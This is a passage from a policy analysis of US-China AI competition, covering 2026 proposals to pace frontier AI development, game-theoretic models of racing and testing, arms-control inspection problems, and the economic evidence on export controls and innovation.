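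Triolo and Qian recommend licences that last several years as a remedy for supply cut-offs. These would help manufacturers plan, but a government can revoke them in a crisis, when manufacturers need them most. Stockpiles are more reliable because they do not depend on the rival's goodwill. A carmaker with a year's supply of magnets can keep working while diplomats negotiate, whereas one with two weeks' supply will ask its government to retaliate. Neither remedy slows research directly.

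Managing rivalry starts to slow the technology somewhat when the aim is to prevent accidents with military AI. The danger predates modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. If an automated system had passed the warning straight to a missile force, no one would have been there to make that judgment. The obvious remedies are to test such systems for longer and to require human approval before they can trigger an attack. Rules for encounters between forces can also help, as the American and Soviet navies found with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Testing and human approval are forms of restraint, because they delay or prevent a deployment, but they apply to a small class of military systems, and a laboratory could keep training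 better models in the meantime.

Rushed deployment is harder to prevent because the rivalry itself causes the rush. Suppose company A will finish a model three months before company B, and proper testing takes two months. If both companies test, both release two months later and A keeps its three-month lead. If only A tests, its lead shrinks to one month. A body could therefore help by setting a shared rule that lets A test without losing part of its lead. But the rule works only by delaying releases. If the companies may keep training in the meantime, the delay mostly affects customers, but a company can then use an untested model internally to build the next one, which is the use that worries Amodei most.

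The expectation of a decisive advantage is the hardest cause to address, because the right remedy depends on whether the expectation is correct. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts that it is in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. If he is right, American and Chinese experts could compare evidence and calm their governments without slowing development.

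If he is wrong, an honest assessment would make things worse. Officials on the losing side would learn that they would soon be at their rival's mercy and had only a few months to act. They could try to protect what the leader might attack, for instance by securing the communication links to their nuclear forces. In Schelling's model, this lowers *h*, the gain from striking first, without requiring anyone to slow down. But nobody knows whether such defences could keep up with rapidly improving AI. If they could not, the two countries would need either limits that each could verify or a slower race.

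Slowing down is not enough either. Amodei wants to slow AI progress while maintaining export controls on China, so that the United States keeps its lead. That could reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but Chinese leaders who fear a decisive American lead would have little reason to feel safer.

### The slowdown proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company could not use a significantly more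 capable model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. The fifth principle was pacing the frontier.

Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new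 frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

Such measures would probably affect AI progress much less than Anthropic's place in the race. Eli Lifland's AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small mainly because research continues while the training run waits.

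Waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lifland's estimates cover two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
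|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are modest because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also depend on companies applying the wait to every model from now on. A delay of about four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Because these measures would slow innovation very little, they would also provide little extra time.

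Some critics want a much greater slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that the driver needs to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause, show China that it is serious, and negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

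In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for direct limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

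Such limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it assigned probability *p*ᵢ to each token that actually came next in a text of *N* tokens, its average loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

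and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability would take the form of a floor on perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published the company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected to using this one as a limit for three reasons. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also argued that the measure is easy to game, and that the limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it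 would not apply.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study of open reasoning models, gives some evidence of how large that gap could be. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A perplexity limit might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the most advanced closed models, especially if a limit led companies to concentrate on other methods, as Kaplan expects. But even halving the pace would be a much larger restraint than a 14-day wait.

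Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, called the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). This criticism is too harsh if someone outside the company decides when the safeguards are good enough, but fair if the company decides, because it could then raise the limit whenever the limit became inconvenient.

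### What a management body could adopt

A board that had promised not to interfere with the pace of technology could not impose a training delay, a waiting period or a capability limit, but it could adopt the parts of these proposals that produce information. American and Chinese companies might report serious incidents to it, or agree on a common way to measure perplexity. Publishing such figures is a confidence-building measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already done it voluntarily. Chinese companies might be less willing. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's results because they would show competitors where the company stood, and a government might regard the same figures as military intelligence.

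Independent evaluators would be harder to share. The US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into Anthropic's offices, so each country would probably send evaluators to its own companies and report the results to the other. The board would then have to decide how much to trust the reports.

A more promising role would be to prepare for a slowdown without ordering one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These might include ways to check how much computing power a company is using for that research. Building the tools would not slow anyone down, and without them two governments that suddenly wanted a joint slowdown could not verify it. But Triolo and Qian would have to qualify their promise that innovation should continue to accelerate,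 because a board that treated acceleration as a fixed aim would have little reason to develop tools for a slowdown.

### A hotline, a testing rule and a chip threshold

Some people object that there is no real difference between managing competition and restraining technology, because even modest guardrails (agreed limits on conduct and channels for communication) restrain somebody. Three examples show that this objection is partly right.

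A hotline would do almost nothing to restrain the technology. In a footnote, Amodei applauds the steps the White House took in September 2026 towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network, officials could use the hotline to say that nobody had ordered the attack. They would lose some secrecy, and the company might have to spend a few days explaining what went wrong, but it could still train and release its next model on schedule.

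A testing rule would slow the release of new models. If developers must test a model for 60 days before releasing it, its users must wait those 60 days, and the wait could grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. If this continues, 60 days of testing would provide less assurance each year. Requiring a clear pass would provide more assurance, but developers might wait indefinitely for a test that could give a clear result. Supporters of a board can reasonably argue that the delay is worthwhile, but they cannot deny that it slows release.

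When American officials forbid the sale to China of chipmaking tools above a certain technical threshold, they mean to slow China's progress and not their own. Triolo and Qian want their board to keep such thresholds up to date while innovation accelerates, which makes sense only if they mean mainly innovation in the United States and allied countries. In their defence, the controls already exist, and a board that removed the outdated ones would leave Chinese companies freer than they are now. But a board that tightened a threshold would slow technology in China, and officials in Beijing would not regard that as merely managing the competition.

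## When does a shared body make a race safer, and at what cost in speed?

A rule requiring both sides to test their AI systems would delay releases, but two governments might follow it without enforcement. That depends largely on how much a state gains by rushing while its rival tests. A simple game with invented numbers shows why.

Two states are each about to finish a powerful AI system. Each decides whether to test its system before using it or rush it into use, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows one state's payoffs in two versions of the game, and the other state faces the same choices and payoffs.

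| Choice | If the rival tests | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** (both versions) | 3 | 0 |
| **Rush** (first version) | 2 | 1 |
| **Rush** (second version) | 4 | 1 |

### When reassurance is enough

In the first version, a state that rushes alone gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both tested. Its untested system might fail at a bad moment, for example, and cost more than the head start was worth. Suppose the state thinks its rival will test with probability *q*. Testing is then worth 3*q*, and rushing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Testing is the better choice when

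3*q* > 1 + *q*, that is, when *q* > ½.

In a race that works like Jervis's Stag Hunt, two governments get 3 each if both test and 1 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will test, rushing has an expected value of 1.4 and testing 1.2, so both rush. If a board raised that estimate to 60%, testing would be worth 1.8 and rushing 1.6, so both would test, even if the board had no power to punish them.

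Promises would not be enough, though. A state that secretly plans to rush still wants its rival to test, because its own payoff is then 2 instead of 1. It will therefore promise to test whether or not it means to. Reassurance has to come from something hard to fake, such as a record of releases the state actually delayed.

### When talk fails

In the second version, a state gets 4 if it rushes while its rival tests, and 3 if both test. If the rival rushes, the state gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing gets it 1 more either way, so the state's beliefs about its rival no longer matter. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which talk can't solve.

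A body could solve this problem by making the expected penalty for rushing greater than 1. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be more than 2. If they catch a tenth, it must be more than 10. That is far more than anything else at stake in the game, and a rival might not believe such a threat.

If the game repeats, the loss of future cooperation can be the penalty for rushing. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and both states test until one rushes, after which both rush in every round. A state that always tests can expect a total payoff of 3/(1 − *p*), while one that rushes now can expect 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Testing is better when *p* is above one third. But the penalty works only if each state can find out that the other has rushed and the first rush does not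 end the race.

### What happens to the pace

How much a shared body delays release depends on what it is compared with. Suppose each state needs 12 months to build its system and two months to test it. A state with no rival would test its system and release it in month 14. Two racing states would skip the tests and release theirs in month 12. A body that persuaded both to test would delay release to month 14, which is two months later than in the race but no later than if each state had no rival.

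Solving the second version may take longer. If inspectors need a month to check the tests, both states release in month 15, a month later than either would have chosen without a rival. Supporters of a board could answer that a state without a rival would have spent less on research. If it had needed 18 months to build the system, it would have released it in month 20, five months after the inspected rivals.

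Triolo and Qian's promise that innovation will not slow is therefore easiest to defend by comparison with a world without rivalry. Any board that stops states from skipping tests will slow releases compared with the existing race.

### Which game are the states playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model that can produce either game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, the country that builds it first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries at the expense of safety, both pay a shared cost *c*. A careful country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. Against a careful rival, haste therefore raises a country's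 expected reward by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

before it pays the shared cost. If *g* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is greater, they are in a coordination game like the first version above, where joint caution and joint haste are both stable.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that *g* is 2. If the shared loss *c* is 1, both countries hurry. If *c* is 3, a country prefers caution when it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above *g*/*c*, or two thirds. If *c* is 8, a probability above one quarter is enough. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore turn a game in which both countries hurry into one in which each prefers caution if it trusts its rival enough, and then reduce the trust required. This is a good argument for the shared assessments a technology board might produce. But if the experts concluded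 that haste was fairly safe, their report would encourage both governments to hurry.

Repeated play does less to sustain joint caution in this model as AGI gets closer, because AGI's arrival ends the game. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, joint caution is stable if it earns a country at least 0.12 more per round in ordinary returns than hurrying alone would. With a 50% chance, it must earn over 1 more per round. Governments that want a self-enforcing agreement therefore have a reason to make it early.

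*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, the race itself could lead to a war between great powers or a loss of control, so states that mainly want to survive should prefer not to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

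*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. In the model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Cooperation is only one of four possible outcomes. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing reassurance. If neither fears it enough, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may want to pause but distrust each other, and this is the case where a board could help most. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Reassuring the laggard would not help then, because the leader's pause is what gives it the chance to overtake.

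Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the paper concludes that a pause serves a state's interests only if that state thinks losing control would be bad enough.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) raises an objection to a body that promises transparency. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

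A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, which can decide the race when μ is small but gains a team little when μ is large.

Armstrong and his co-authors then compared three cases. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. These are the risks of disaster that their formulas give for some sample values:

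| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it lets teams see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level it is no longer worthwhile for the second team to cut corners to catch up. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster.

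A board can't stop a laboratory from knowing its own capabilities, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% for two bitter rivals, but reduces it from 56% to 42% when they have less enmity and μ is low. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others, though they concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

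The table also supports the case for a board. If regular meetings halved the enmity between the two bitter rivals, the risk with public information would fall from 42% to 23%, compared with 33% under secrecy alone. Nobody knows whether meetings would have such a large effect, but a board's influence on enmity could matter more than its disclosures.

What the board discloses also matters. The teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas the states in the testing game need to know whether their rival will test. A board could confirm that a company had finished its tests but not publish the scores. A shared measure of each company's model capabilities would be closer to the information that worries Armstrong and his co-authors, because it would help each company judge how close its rivals are.

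### How later models change the result

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If one state leads by *d* after both have chosen their safety levels, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, 95% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 10.

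In this model, public information leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but to take more risks when they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is high, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. The objection to transparency therefore holds only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

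Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and US Air Force analysts believed that it was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Reliable information might have prevented some of this build-up. But the very public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to launch their own within four months. These examples illustrate the model but are too few to test it, and the missile build-up was more about numbers than neglected safety.

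In the model, disclosure appears to help most early in the race, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and may become harmful near the end. This would be a problem for a permanent board, because if it published capabilities for years and then stopped, each government might take the silence as a sign that the other was about to win.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is making companies and countries cut corners. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that combining speed with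 openness would be safer. They expect states to see a race as more decisive when progress looks fast and certain, and in their model openness does the most harm in decisive races.

The size of the gap matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a laggard usually waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it gambles on a risky system, and the danger falls if it catches up. This is awkward for American policy, because export controls that leave China far behind might discourage it from racing, while those that leave it slightly behind might encourage it to take risks.

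The same paper warns that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose a state uses a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster because a more powerful one has a 30% chance. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. If the state switches to it, the state's risk triples from 5% to 15%. A board that shared safety methods would therefore need to monitor how governments used them.

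The leader could share other technical discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain ranges. Washington would also have to give Beijing the kind of knowledge it now tries to withhold.

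The loss of speed is clearer in models with more than two racers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI is likely to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. A body that got the firms to act more like a single developer would make AGI safer partly by delaying it.

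There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who competed in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but increased their own risk of a setback. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

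Players in the experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. If governments respond to their rivals in a similar way, evidence that a rival is testing could be very useful. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

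### What inspectors would see

States in a Prisoner's Dilemma need inspection, but inspection can endanger the state that allows it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this danger is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors must see enough to know that the other side is keeping the deal, but what they see may also help their government attack that side or reveal its other military strengths. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the states cannot make a deal. The paper's appendix shows that its main results still hold when both sides may be building weapons, as the United States and China would be.

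The second version of the testing game shows how little room there can be for a deal. With a penalty of 2.5, inspectors must catch more than 40% of cheating. Suppose an inspection that thorough reduces each state's payoff by *L* because it makes the state less secure. Each state then gets 3 − *L* from the deal and 1 if both rush, so the deal benefits them only if *L* is less than 2. A penalty of 5 would make a deal easier, because inspectors would need to catch only a little over 20% of cheating and could see less. But false accusations would then do more damage, and it is hard to say what penalty of that size two superpowers could impose on each other.

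The more inspectors have to prove about a model evaluation, the more sensitive information they need to see. They might need only dated records to check that a company waited 60 days before releasing a model. To check that the company tested it properly, they would need the tests and the results, which show what the model can do. The results of a cybersecurity test might include software flaws that the inspectors' government could exploit. To check that the company released the same model it tested, inspectors might need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copied those would have the model.

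Data centres raise similar difficulties. A centre's electricity use can show an inspector roughly how much computing it does, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Finding out might mean looking at the work itself, some of which could be military. Even a short visit would show where the power and cooling systems are, which would be useful to a saboteur. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists hiding AGI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack on them. He also warns that openness can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

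In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument builds on their 2023 paper *Dual Use Deception*, which examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's other forces. But civilian and military AI systems look alike and are found throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think that checking limits on the most general models would probably expose algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and that the harm to security would always outweigh the benefits.

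That is probably true of a cap on what models can do, but a narrower rule, such as the 60-day wait, would need less disclosure. Vaynman and Volpe's alternative also depends on inspection. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military AI clearly, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks, and check compliance through regular audits. Governments are likely to guard the military systems being audited even more closely than commercial ones.

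Some rivals accept inspection. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that already had an informal understanding may then put it in writing and add light monitoring, while those that expect deception may risk an agreement with intensive checks. If this applies to AI, a board would benefit from having simple inspection methods ready before such an opportunity appears.

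### Which model fits the United States and China?

Whether a shared body makes a race safer depends first on how much a country would gain by winning, compared with the harm both would suffer from haste. James Fearon, also in the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because nobody could test such an attack properly in advance and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, which is its most important protection, and the two countries are more likely to be in the game that reassurance can solve.

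But governments act on what they believe, and there is little good evidence of what they believe. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and open letters from researchers to show that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such figures are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington believe, and weaker evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

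It also matters whether skipping tests would change who wins. If the American lead over China is six months, which is within Amodei's estimate, an American company could spend two months on testing and still finish first, and a Chinese company could not catch up by skipping two months of tests. Both countries could then test without changing who wins. If the gap is much smaller, as Vaynman and Volpe assume, the temptation to rush is stronger. China also resembles the capable laggard that Stafford and his co-authors worry about, but nobody has a reliable measure of how hostile the two governments are, as these models define hostility.

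It is even less certain whether small leads are decisive. In 2023 Emery-Xu and his co-authors cited experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied, which makes a decisive race more plausible and publishing capabilities riskier. But companies keep overtaking one another with new models, and so far no release has ended the race. As long as that continues, the race is a repeated game, and a country that breaks a testing agreement risks losing future cooperation.

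Most of these models treat each country as a single player. But the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, so one that spent two months on testing could easily lose its lead. Competition among American companies may therefore create more pressure to rush than competition between the United States and China. Even if a board convinced Washington that Chinese companies were testing their AI systems, American companies would still have a reason to skip tests because of each other. The US government would probably need a testing rule at home before it could credibly promise Beijing that American companies would test.

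## Do stable rules help or hinder innovation?

A testing rule delays a release by a predictable number of months. The effects of other measures a technology-competition body might take are harder to estimate, because they depend on how companies and researchers respond. Economists have measured such responses to export controls, limits on scientific collaboration, wartime secrecy and defence spending. Nobody has measured the effect of the body itself, so the evidence covers only policies it might handle.

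### How stable rules could speed up research

Predictable rules make it safer to invest early. Suppose an American toolmaker can spend $100 million developing a new machine. It will earn $180 million if it is allowed to sell the machine to China and $60 million if it isn't, and it thinks the two are equally likely. If it invests now, its expected profit is $20 million. If it waits a year for the government to decide, it can invest only if sales are allowed. That gives it an even chance of an $80 million profit, or $40 million on average, so it will wait unless the delay costs more than $20 million.

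Now suppose the government fixes a quota for several years, and the company is certain to earn $120 million. Its expected profit is still $20 million, but it has no reason to wait, so it starts at once. The machine arrives a year earlier even though the rule is no more generous on average.

There is some evidence that uncertainty deters even lawful trade. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers appeared on US control lists, such as the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. These suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. They probably feared that more customers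 would be listed, or that unlisted buyers would resell their goods to listed ones. A board that made clear which customers were safe to supply might recover some of this trade.

Triolo and Qian's trusted-company licences are meant to do this, but an earlier American scheme had disappointing results. In 2007 the US government began requiring a licence to export certain goods with civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. It also let approved Chinese companies buy such goods more easily. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that most Chinese companies could not meet the strict requirements, and that many American exporters avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble.

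The same rule better supports the argument for technical review. The draft covered 77 categories of goods. After public objections, officials considered each item's military uses, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, and dropped 18 categories. But they did this before the rule took effect, when companies were already complaining and no agency had to admit that an existing control was useless. Controls have tended to accumulate since then. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

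Steady supplies of minerals and chips would keep factories running. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo expected China's mineral restrictions to stop production at some electric vehicle makers. He did not estimate the harm to research, and shortages can also encourage it. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and more innovation in the industries that use rare earths. A board that kept minerals flowing would protect production but might weaken the incentive to find substitutes.

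Supporters can also argue that early agreement on tests would prevent sudden bans. Suppose someone uses an AI model to shut down a city's water supply. Without an agreed test, officials would not know which other models could do the same, and might suspend them all for months. A test would let them suspend only the models that failed it. This argument is plausible, but the test would help only if it covered the danger that arose, and frightened politicians might ignore the results.

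### How a board could slow research down

Committees often find it easier to impose a restriction than to lift one. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes an extreme case from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, forbidding the applicants to disclose their inventions. Any one of four advising agencies could have an order imposed by recommending it, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. Officials tended to be cautious and leave the orders in place.

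When the war ended, officials reversed the default, so that every order would lapse on 30 November 1945 unless an agency asked for an exception. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy. Peace had also made the agencies less cautious, so the new default was not the only cause of the drop. Still, a technology board could copy it by letting each export control expire unless an agency made a case for renewal. Under a review without such a deadline, a control stays in place if officials do nothing.

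Shared thresholds may also favour large companies. If a compulsory AI test costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 50%. The large company is also more likely to have helped write the test. Export rules cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report that small and medium-sized American exporters had particular trouble working out which Chinese buyers had military ties.

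A body with a wide scope could also bring more research under review. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, but Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scientific Isolation?* that only a small share of the cases included espionage charges. In many cases, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations or income while receiving federal money. The effect spread well beyond the people accused. In a 2021 survey, 16% of scientists at top American universities who had recently done research involving China said they had cut short or suspended a collaboration. Prosecutions are more frightening than a board's reviews, but a board covering AI, chips and biotechnology would deal with far more scientists than the prosecutors did.

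### What controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues compared the affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China. When a Chinese customer joined a control list, the supplier's share price fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Revenue later fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. In the three years after a listing, suppliers did not make up for the lost customers with business at home or in allied countries.

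Census Bureau economists found that costs spread similarly after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. The affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

Michael Spence argued that a smaller market reduces the reward for innovation, which suggests that these companies would also do less research. The evidence that they do is much weaker. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, and their main results do not include research budgets. In the 2024 CSIS report *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. He found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

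Both findings can be true, because a company that loses sales may cut jobs before it cuts research. Schumacher's data also cover only about two years after the October 2022 controls, when demand for AI chips was soaring, and harm to long projects would take longer to appear.

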